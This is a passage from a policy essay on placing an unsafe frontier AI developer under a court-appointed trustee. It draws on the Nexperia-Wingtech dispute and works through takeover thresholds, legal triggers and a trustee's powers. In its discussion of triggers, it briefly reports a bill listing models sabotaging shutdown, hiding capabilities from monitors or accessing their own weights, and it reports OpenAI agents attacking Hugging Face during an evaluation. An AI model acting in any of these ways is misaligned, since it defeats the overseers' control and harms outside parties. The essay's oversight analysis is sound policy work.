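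The court's measures stayed in place after Karremans suspended his order, so Nexperia did not return to Chinese control, contrary to some press reports. Karremans gave those measures as one reason he felt able to suspend the order. Pressure from China had helped persuade the minister to back down, but he had no power to reverse the court's decision as part of a deal. The court's independence protects an outside trustee from political bargaining. It also meant that the Dutch government could not offer Zhang's return to end the shortage, even if it had wanted to.

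### The investigation ordered in February 2026

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept all of its temporary measures. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation because he feared sanctions, and that he had restricted the powers of European managers.

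The court had a practical reason for leaving the outsiders in charge: it wanted a period of calm under managers who could act decisively despite the dispute. Since October, the Chinese part of the business had split from the European and Southeast Asian parts, disrupting production and putting deliveries at risk. But the split began after the court first intervened, so the court was partly relying on damage that its own measures may have helped cause.

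Two investigators will report to the court and the parties, and such investigations often take more than six months. Wingtech said it regretted that the court had not restored its rights as a shareholder, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). It welcomed what it described as the extension of the investigation to Nexperia's interim managers.

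There is also good reason to investigate the people who asked the court to act, because they were among those who gained from it. Ruben Lichtenberg, the chief legal officer, remained a director, and the finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive, as Nexperia announced. Keeping them on meant the company always had leaders who knew the business, as a complete outsider would not have. Dierick's deciding vote limits what they can do, but he also depends on them for much of what he knows about the company.

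### The Chinese subsidiaries break away

Nexperia's Chinese arm and its headquarters blame each other for the split. The Chinese arm said headquarters had interrupted its wafer supply. Headquarters said the Chinese managers had ignored its instructions, and that it was still supplying wafers by other routes, including direct sales to customers.

The custodian holds nearly all the shares in the Dutch holding company, and the Dutch group owns the Chinese subsidiaries, so the Dutch appointees should have been able to replace the subsidiaries' managers easily. But the managers were in China, and the appointees would have needed help from Chinese courts and officials to remove them.

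The Chinese arm used the time to become independent. By September 2026 it had restarted the Dongguan plant and largely rebuilt its supply chain within China, according to Yicai Global. The following month, Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reported that headquarters could not get proper financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries. The court's appointees say Wingtech now controls them. To replace the lost supply, Nexperia is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers.

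The Chinese arm needed about a year to cope without European wafers. An AI developer's foreign office might need much less time if it already had a copy of the company's models and access to local computers.

### Conflicting orders from two countries

In May 2026 Wingtech also sued in China, asking a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from several Nexperia companies and managers. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On November 2 the court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) puts the fine for disobeying at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day.

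In response, the Enterprise Chamber found on November 11 that Wingtech was undermining the court's earlier rulings and had committed an "abuse of law", according to a Nexperia statement cited in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, in which it sought to end the Dutch investigation and demanded all of Nexperia's shares for free if the investigation continued. The court also barred Wingtech from using the November 2 order to stop Nexperia from selling assets or looking for investors.

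According to Wingtech, most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total. At the daily rate, Wingtech would reach the cap for one obligation in 20 days.

Wingtech plans to appeal. It argues that the ruling has no factual basis and is meant to stop lawsuits in another country, which it says a Dutch court has no authority to do. It also says the ruling has no effect in China and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese orders could be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. A Nexperia manager who signs a sale that the Dutch court allows could therefore be fined in Dongguan.

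The Dutch fines are several hundred times larger than the Chinese ones, but a court can usually collect only from property within its reach. Wingtech's most valuable property in the Netherlands is probably its shares in Nexperia. Selling them to collect the fines would turn temporary custody into a permanent loss, which Wingtech accuses the court's appointees of wanting.

The claims for damages are also growing. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they broke internal agreements and built a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the allegations. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that Wingtech is seeking $8 billion from the Dutch government, although legal experts think it is very unlikely to get that much. An order against a foreign-owned AI developer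 could expose a government to a similar claim, even if an independent court issued it.

### Whether Wingtech can regain control

The court's measures last until it decides, at a party's request, that they are no longer necessary. The court has set no deadline and no list of conditions for Wingtech to meet. By comparison, PG&E knew that meeting its safety targets for 18 months could end a receivership.

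The court's appointees have since given a reason for refusing to return control to Wingtech. They say that doing so would seriously endanger Nexperia's ability to operate, because of export controls and other policies in several major countries. Wingtech may be unable to fix this, since better management would not help if those countries object to who owns the company.

Wingtech says the appointees' preferred solution is a plan called "Two Circles". Under this plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, while outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest of Nexperia and leave Wingtech with a minority. Wingtech calls this expropriation and discrimination against Chinese investors, but remains willing to negotiate. The appointees say they are not trying to expropriate Wingtech and are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. But the court has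 allowed them to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake, and Wingtech may not talk to those investors without the appointees' written consent.

Before the February ruling, Harold Koster, a professor of company law, suggested a political solution, according to Leiden University's *Dutch Enterprise Chamber examines abuses at Nexperia* (2026). The two governments could probably do more than the court about export licenses and Chinese lawsuits. But Wingtech would still have to agree to any sale that China was expected to recognize, and it needs a deal less the longer Nexperia's Chinese factories can manage without the rest of the company.

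## Applying the mechanism to a solvent frontier AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for putting an AI developer under a trustee, receiver or conservator because it is unsafe. Existing proposals would either leave the company's leaders in place or move it straight into public ownership. An intermediate option would have to borrow from the laws on banks, utilities and bankrupt companies, and address some problems that a steelworks or a chipmaker doesn't have.

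### The nearest proposals

The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that a supervisory authority could revoke a developer's license. It also noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies. A regulator with similar power over AI developers could remove a reckless chief executive, but the same board would choose the next one.

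*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside supervisor who can stop a system but does not run the company. A lab would first publish who makes its important decisions. A contract would later give the supervisor the power to stop the lab, and eventually a law would make the arrangement binding.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a developer's activities as a whole instead of only its models. Its examples include how a company protects its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging safety systems. Carnegie takes no position on how strict the rules should be, but its argument helps the case for a trustee, because withdrawing one model would not fix failures in either area.

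Other writers want the state to own the companies. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into government agencies if investors lose faith in them, so his trigger is financial. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants nationalization because he considers the technology dangerous. The public fund in Senator Sanders's share-tax proposal would have voting rights and board seats, according to Fortune (2026), whether or not a company had broken any safety duty.

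Developers have asked for limits on what they build. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), but he did not suggest that it should be able to replace him as chief executive.

### When control should change hands

Economists have a theory of why control should depend on a company's condition. It goes back to a 1992 paper by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton that models a founder who needs an investor's money. A contract can't list every decision the company will face, so the two sides agree on who will decide. *A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (Gao, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses a version of this model in which a manager borrows from a lender.

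The manager always wants to continue the project because running it brings personal benefits. The lender always wants to restructure it because that recovers some money even if the project fails. Continuing is better for the two of them together when the project is in good condition, and restructuring is better when it is in bad condition, so neither should always be in control. A loan contract can leave the manager in control after a good accounting report and give the lender control after a bad one.

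The same reasoning gives a rule for an AI developer. Let p be the probability that the developer is seriously unsafe, W the loss from taking over a developer that is not, and U the loss from leaving an unsafe one alone. Leaving the developer alone has an expected cost of p × U. Taking it over has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The takeover is better when p × U is larger than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

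p > W / (W + U)

Suppose a wrongful takeover would do 60 units of harm and leaving an unsafe developer alone would do 240. The government should then take over only if the probability that the developer is unsafe exceeds 60 / (60 + 240), or 20 percent. At a probability of 30 percent, the expected harm is 72 from leaving the developer alone and 42 from a takeover. At 10 percent, the figures are 24 and 54, so the government should leave the developer alone.

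Gao and colleagues assume that wrongly restructuring a good project costs more than wrongly continuing a bad one, which puts the threshold in their model above 50 percent. For an AI developer, the threshold falls below 50 percent if the harm to the public from an unsafe company is larger than the damage from a mistaken takeover.

The rule as stated assumes that a trustee would prevent the whole loss, which the commissioners at Ilva did not do. If the trustee would prevent only half of it, the 240 in the formula becomes 120 and the threshold rises to 33 percent. If the trustee would prevent a quarter, the threshold is 50 percent. A government with no competent person to appoint therefore needs much stronger evidence before it acts.

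The answer also depends heavily on U. Someone who thinks an unsafe developer could cause a loss of 6,000 would take it over at a probability of about 1 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. With numbers like his, the formula could justify taking over every frontier developer at once. But his estimate covers the whole industry, so a judge can't use it to decide whether one company is more dangerous than its competitors. If they are all equally dangerous, limits that apply to all of them make more sense than appointing a trustee at one.

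### Errors in the evidence

A government can't observe p directly, so it has to rely on tests, audits and incident reports. Suppose 2 percent of developers are seriously unsafe, and an audit fails 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 developers, 16 unsafe ones and 98 others would fail. A developer that fails would have about a 14 percent chance of being seriously unsafe, which is not enough under the 20 percent rule. If it also failed a second audit whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, the chance would rise to about 57 percent. There are too few frontier developers to measure these error rates well, but the example shows why one failed audit is weak grounds for a takeover.

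Companies also influence how regulators measure their safety. Gao and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where an accounting rule gives a healthy company a bad report, from undue optimism, where it gives an unhealthy company a good one. In their model, a manager who privately discovers a false alarm always reveals it. A manager who discovers undue optimism reveals it only if the error is small, because correcting a large one would give too much to the lender.

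An AI developer that writes its own safety framework has a similar choice. It will probably complain about a test that wrongly flags a safe model, but may keep quiet about one that misses a dangerous capability. The temptation to keep quiet is likely stronger than in the lending model. A manager who admits to being too optimistic at least gets a lower interest rate, whereas a developer that admits its tests are too easy may get nothing in return except more expensive tests. The lender can also check a proposed correction for free, whereas checking a correction to an AI evaluation is rarely free.

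There is good reason to choose tests that err toward false alarms, since the company will find and report those errors itself. Regulators should then spend most of their effort looking for dangers the tests miss.

### Turning the rule into a legal trigger

A judge would be uncomfortable with a 20 percent threshold, because civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. At a probability of exactly 20 percent, four out of five developers taken over would not have been seriously unsafe.

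Banking law avoids this problem by listing conduct that a regulator can prove, such as willfully violating a final order or refusing an inspection. An AI statute could do the same. A court might appoint a trustee if the developer:

- willfully disobeyed a final safety order;
- failed to carry out a corrective plan that it had agreed to;
- hid evidence about a serious risk, or refused to let inspectors see it; or
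- had a serious incident that its current leaders were unable or unwilling to correct.

The government would have to prove one of these facts by the ordinary civil standard. Each is strong evidence about the company's safety, so the court would not need to assign a number to p.

An incident alone would be a poor trigger for transferring control. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts unauthorized access and exfiltration (copying data out) among its critical safety incidents. That is sensible for reporting, but a foreign intelligence service could steal data from even a careful developer, so a theft would not by itself show that the developer had failed its safety duties.

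Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists incidents that reveal more about whether a company controls its systems. They include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The list also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage.

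The bill only counts events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't count. One could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into Hugging Face's computers. A takeover law should avoid this dispute by covering any test whose effects reach outsiders.

### Why the owners would propose a plan

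Once a trustee is in charge, someone has to propose a plan for making the company safe. At a solvent company, the owners have the most to gain from proposing one.

A hypothetical developer is worth 500 and has debts of 50, so its shares are worth 450. Under a trustee, it loses 2 percent of its value each month because it releases products later and some customers leave. A safety plan that the court would accept costs 20.

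| When the plan takes effect | Value of the company after paying for the plan | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 480 | 430 |
| After six months | 423 | 373 |

Six months of delay costs the shareholders about 57, nearly three times the cost of the plan. After a little over two months, the decline has cost them more than the plan would have, so they should want to propose something quickly.

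The actual decline could be faster than 2 percent. The blogger jhallard, who worked at a frontier developer, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the leading labs overtake each other within weeks or even days.

The creditors have much less reason to act. If the company shrank by 2 percent a month, it would take about nine and a half years to go from 500 to 50. Until then its assets would cover everything it owes them, so they would gain little by paying experts to design a safety program. PG&E's creditors proposed a rival plan partly because they could hope to own the company.

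Shareholders and managers may also disagree. A chief executive who expects to lose the job under any acceptable plan might prefer to wait and fight, so the law should let shareholders file plans without the managers' consent. If a developer's shares were worth $1 trillion and fell by 2 percent in the first month, an investor with 1 percent of them would lose $200 million, enough to hire many safety researchers. Small shareholders, with less to lose, would mostly leave it to others to prepare a plan.

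Owners want the cheapest plan that will get their company back, which may not be the safest one. They have a reason to write a plan, but someone else has to judge whether it is good enough.

### What an automatic return would do

If the law returned control after two months whatever happened, the owners in the example would wait, because waiting would cost them 19.8 and the plan would cost 20. The old board would then come back without having fixed anything.

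With a six-month limit, they would still propose the plan costing 20, because waiting would cost 57, but they would not propose one costing 60. A fixed return date therefore discourages the most expensive safeguards, which may be the ones the company most needs. If the company regained half of its lost value once the old managers returned, waiting six months would cost only about 29, and even a plan costing 30 would not be worth proposing.

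Owners will make the same calculation without a date in the statute if they expect the government to give in after an election or after customers complain.

A takeover with no time limit has the opposite problem: it can go on indefinitely. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship for 18 years. One way to avoid both problems is to require the government to prove every few months that the grounds for the takeover still exist. Owners who had done nothing would struggle to dispute the government's case, while owners who had carried out their plan would get the company back even if the regulator wanted to keep it.

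The regulator would also need a deadline for responding to a plan, perhaps 60 days, after which the owners could take the plan directly to the judge. If nobody had filed an acceptable plan within a year, the court could invite proposals from the trustee, outside investors, and the guardians at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The trustee's powers

A trustee needs enough power to make the company safe, but some decisions can't be undone. The following division is one possibility:

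| Area | What the trustee could do alone | What would need the court's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause a run, or order safety tests before it continues | Start training a more capable model |
| Release | Delay or withdraw a model | Release a more capable model |
| Weights | Restrict access and secure every copy | Delete, sell or license them |
| Staff | Hire, suspend and reassign people, and protect those who report dangers | Dismiss large parts of the workforce |
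| Spending | Pay wages, suppliers, and the cost of security and testing | Borrow heavily, sell a business or end a major computing contract |

The power over training matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did.

The trustee's most urgent task on the first day is to secure the model's weights. A model is far easier to copy than a factory, and the company's foreign offices or cloud suppliers may hold copies. An office with its own copy could break away much faster than Nexperia's Chinese factories did. The trustee would have to know where every copy was and who could access it. Lieu's bill requires a company under a shutdown order to preserve its weights and operating records. The same rule makes sense for a trustee, because deleting a model would destroy evidence and could cost the owners billions.

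The trustee shouldn't be able to remove safeguards without approval from the people who judge the plan. Otherwise a trustee under pressure to raise money or to please a government customer could make the company more dangerous than it was before.

### Who decides that a plan is safe

The trustee would be poorly placed to assess a plan, because approving one would end the trustee's job. A judge can decide whether a company disobeyed an order but can't evaluate a model.

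ARI describes a possible source of expertise in a scenario about an imaginary lab called Unicorn. Federal examiners work inside Unicorn all the time. Forty-five days before Unicorn plans to start using a new model internally, a separate team of specialists from a national laboratory arrives to test it. Each specialist team covers one kind of risk at every large developer, so it can compare Unicorn with its competitors.

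Examiners like these would be useful in a takeover because they would already know the company's systems and staff. But they might be embarrassed by a failure they had missed, so it would be better for the outside specialists to assess the plan and for the examiners to give them evidence. The court could then hear objections from the owners' experts before deciding.

The measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that a takeover law would need do not yet exist at the necessary scale. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation on the same grounds, noting that they mostly still have to be built. A takeover law would depend on them even more than the blueprint does, because mistakes would have worse consequences.

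The specialists also could not certify that a developer's future models would be safe. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making systems far smarter than people behave as intended. If a court required proof of future safety before ending the trustee's control, no developer could provide it and the trustee would never leave.

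The test for returning control has to be narrower. The company could be required to show that it had corrected the failures that led to the takeover, that it was meeting its legal duties, and that outsiders had tested the new safeguards. The specialists should choose those tests. Counting completed measures would repeat the mistake at Ilva, where a company could complete most of them and leave the big ones undone.

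### If the researchers leave

A trustee can take over the board in a day but can't make anyone come to work. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit. jhallard describes how a lab could fall apart under government pressure even without a mass walkout. In this scenario, people stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave in a month, and their teams have to reorganize around systems those researchers understood best. Many senior researchers are already rich, and California doesn't let employers enforce non-compete agreements, so they can easily leave for another lab.

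In his scenario, the government forces Anthropic to strip out a model's refusals, so the safety researchers are the first to leave. But a trustee appointed because managers had ignored safety warnings might persuade those researchers to stay. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

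The people who build capabilities might leave, especially if the trustee stopped their projects. That would lower the company's value and move their knowledge to a competitor that might be no safer. Retention pay would help keep those who care about money. The others would care more that the trustee published the evidence of what had gone wrong and said when their work could restart.

### Paying for computers that nobody is using

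Frontier developers buy computing capacity years ahead. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of it. The part it can't cancel would be roughly $414 billion, or an average of $41 billion a year.

A trustee who stopped training would still owe this money, and could make a solvent developer insolvent if revenue also fell. The debt of 50 in the earlier example excludes these contracts. If the company also had fixed commitments of 400 that it could neither cancel nor resell, the shareholders would have little left to lose and the cloud companies would have far more reason to care about the plan. But cloud companies want the developer to keep using their machines, which is not quite the same as wanting it to be safe.

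Congress could reduce the problem by letting the trustee resell unused computing capacity. Competitors would probably buy it, since the industry is short of computers, but they might use it to train models just as dangerous as the one the trustee had stopped.

Partial control would be cheaper. If the trustee kept existing products on sale and stopped only the risky work, the company would still have revenue to pay its suppliers.

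### Who could do the job

Very few people know how to run a frontier developer, and most of them work for one, own shares in one, or recently left one. A former executive of a competitor would understand the work but have an obvious conflict of interest as trustee. An independent bankruptcy specialist might not know which warnings to take seriously.

A small team could cover more of these skills than one person. The court could appoint an experienced manager as trustee and require a technical deputy, as Italy did when it paired Bondi with a former environment minister. A standing list of candidates who had already sold their shares and passed security checks would save weeks.

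Preparing a plan to take over an AI developer may not be enough, because officials might not use it. Zhang (2026) points out that American banks and regulators had spent years on living wills and on a special procedure for taking over very large institutions. When customers started withdrawing their money in March 2023, officials used neither.

A rehearsal would be more convincing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to show that somebody has used or tested its stopping arrangements under independent observation. Regulators could test a takeover the same way, by checking once a year whether an outsider could get administrator access, find all copies of the weights and pause a training run. This would expose missing passwords before an emergency, but the test itself would have to be very secure.

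### A government that wants something else

The most worrying objection is that a government could use a safety law to make a developer less safe. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. It then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to jhallard. An administration that wanted unrestricted military use could get it much more easily through a friendly trustee than through a lawsuit.

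Vague standards add to this danger. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, says the administration was in effect licensing new models in mid-2026, although nobody, including its own officials, seemed to know the requirements. When requirements are unclear, companies can't tell how to comply, and officials can accuse any company they dislike of violating them.

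The government could also have money at stake. After OpenAI discussed giving the United States 5 percent of the company, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that officials would then have a financial interest in decisions about limiting a release. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump has since told TIME he might take stakes in both companies. He had in mind the Intel deal, in which the government bought about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker without a board seat. Such a stake wouldn't give the government control, but an official who could also request a trustee would have influence over the company and a reason to protect its share price.

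Some limits would help:

- A court, not the administration, would make the appointment.
- The statute would list the grounds and exclude disputes over contracts, prices or political opinions.
- The trustee could not change a product's safeguards at the request of a government customer.
- The trustee would publish any instruction from an official, with a delay if security required it.
- Agencies that held shares in a developer could not ask for a trustee at that company or at its competitors.

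If only the administration could invoke the law, a president who opposes regulation might never use it. Trump, for example, has rejected calls to slow development. Congress could also let an independent commission or a group of state attorneys general invoke it. That would make it harder for an administration to protect a favored company, but it would also let more officials bring weak cases for publicity.

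### What competitors would gain

If a trustee slowed one developer, its customers could move to another. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a lab that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A court-ordered pause could have the same result.

In the formula, if half of the danger the trustee prevents reappears at competitors, the 240 again falls to 120 and the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. A takeover makes most sense when one developer is clearly worse than the rest, because its customers and researchers would then mostly move to safer companies, and everyone else would see what happens to a developer that ignores an order.

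David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that benefit the big companies that support them. He argues that large labs can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. That objection is weaker against a takeover law, which would apply only to the largest developers and cost them nothing until they broke their duties. The risk of capture would come from competitors who supplied the evidence, recommended the trustee or hoped to buy the company's technology, so a court should at least know who those competitors are.

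### Constitutional claims

The shareholders would probably argue that the takeover was a taking of their property and that, unlike bank owners, they never accepted the risk of seizure in exchange for a charter and deposit insurance.

Congress could try to create such an exchange by offering a federal license that protects its holder from conflicting state rules. Developers want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and the Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's framework describes that override in much more detail than the process for testing models. In return for the license, a developer would agree that a trustee could take control if it failed its safety duties. A developer that declined would remain subject to state law.

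The argument might not work, because deposit insurance is a valuable government service, whereas relief from state rules may look more like the removal of a burden. Judges could also doubt that developers accepted the license freely if no large developer could realistically refuse it. Developers founded after the law passed would have the weakest claim to compensation, since their investors would have known the terms.

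A newer issue is whether a trustee could change how a model behaves. According to jhallard, some commentators argue that forcing a company to make such changes could raise new constitutional questions. These would probably include free speech. A trustee would have a good defense for improving security or delaying a release, because neither requires the model to express an opinion. That defense would not cover retraining the model to answer political questions differently, which the statute should forbid.

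Finally, the owners are entitled to a fair procedure, which should normally include a hearing before a judge appoints the trustee. If there were evidence that managers were about to copy the weights abroad or destroy records, the judge could appoint a temporary trustee first and hear the company within days, as the Dutch court did with Nexperia's shareholder.

### Compared with a stop order

A stop order will usually be a better first response than transferring control to a trustee. Lieu argues that the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models was an improvised trade measure, with no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow a model down, disable one capability or shut it off. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within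 five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. It also leaves the company's managers to find out what went wrong.

The earlier numbers can show when a takeover adds something. Suppose a stop order would prevent 180 of the 240 in harm from an unsafe developer, and would cost 10 if the developer turned out to be safe. The takeover still costs 60 if it is wrong and prevents all of the harm if it is right. The best choice then depends on the probability that the developer is seriously unsafe:

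| Probability of serious unsafety | Response with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Below about 5 percent | Leave the company alone |
| About 5 to 45 percent | Stop order |
| Above about 45 percent | Outside trustee |

If a stop order is available, the threshold for a takeover rises from 20 percent to about 45 percent, because the trustee has to prevent only the harm that the order would miss. If the managers are likely to disobey the order or hide the next problem, the order prevents less harm and the threshold falls again. Disobedience is therefore a better trigger for a takeover than the danger of any single model.

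### Compared with nationalization

Nationalization would give the government more lasting control and remove the shareholders' interest in a cheap plan. It would also remove the people with the strongest financial reason to fix the company quickly. The government would have to pay for the shares, and it would then both regulate the company and receive its profits. Italy had that conflict of interest at Ilva even before it owned the company.

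Shareholders can regain control from a trustee, so the arrangement can end. But it could accidentally turn into nationalization. In jhallard's scenario, government pressure frightens investors, the lab can no longer pay for its computers, and the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

A trustee who ran out of cash could start the same process. The court could lower the risk by requiring the trustee to seek private loans first, and by treating any government money as a loan with a fixed repayment schedule. It should avoid the Treasury's terms for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, under which paying dividends never reduced the debt.
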